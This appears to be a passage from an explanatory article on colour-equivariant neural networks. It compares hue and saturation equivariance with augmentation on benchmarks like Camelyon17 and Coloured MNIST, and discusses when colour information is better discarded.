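With three hues and filters three pixels wide, an equivariant network needs about four times as many multiplications as an ordinary one with the same number of channels. Lengyel and colleagues reduced the number of channels to keep the number of weights equal, which leaves less capacity for everything besides hue. That may explain why the fully equivariant network did worse than the ordinary one on ImageNet.

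Later work extends the idea beyond hue. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) added saturation and brightness, but these have a minimum and a maximum, whereas hue runs in a circle. Shifting a vivid colour towards still higher saturation hits the limit, and shifting it back doesn't recover the original. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, solve this by placing saturation on a circle too:

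saturation, measured from the middle of its range = (c/2) × sin θ

where c is the width of the range. As the angle θ increases, saturation rises to its maximum and comes down again, so no value ever gets cut off. Their measure of error in saturation equivariance fell from 0.445 to about 0.000005.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 71.1% of Camelyon17's tissue slides correctly. Hue equivariance raised this only to 72.5%, but saturation equivariance raised it to 87.9%. They attribute the difference to uneven saturation across the dataset. If they are right, it is puzzling that RandAugment's Color operation, which also changes saturation, hurt performance on the same dataset. Equivariance to hue, saturation and brightness together gave only 80.0%, probably because it required cutting more of the network's channels. To choose the right equivariance, an engineer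 therefore has to know which colour property varies, much as with targeted augmentation.

Ordinary augmentation is still competitive with the new equivariant network. On six sets of photographs with reduced saturation, a version of the network had the lowest error on five, though not always the same version. On the sixth, AugMix had an error of 35.5%, against 40.0% for the best version of the network. Yang and colleagues also warn that equivariance can reduce accuracy when colours hardly shift.

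### When colour is better discarded

Ignoring colour is sometimes harmless or even helpful. In Coloured MNIST's test set, the link between colour and label is the reverse of what it was in training, so a network that ignores colour is right far more often than one that uses it. Face matching is almost as accurate without colour, and a robot with only one ball to pick up doesn't need to know the ball's colour.

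Lengyel and colleagues tested how much colour must vary before a network does better by ignoring it. They gave the ten digits typical hues spaced 36° apart, then varied the hue of each image around the typical hue for its digit. The equivariant network was more accurate when this variation was small, but the colour-invariant network did better once the standard deviation reached about 48°, more than the spacing between neighbouring hues. At that point, colour was a poor guide to the digit, and encoding it used capacity that the equivariant network needed for shape.

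Someone building a classifier for one purpose can often judge whether colour matters to the task. The developer of a general-purpose model can't, because some users will want to match faces and others to sort fruit. It is safer for such a model to keep colour in its features, because each user's final classifier can learn to ignore colour but can't recover it once the features have lost it.
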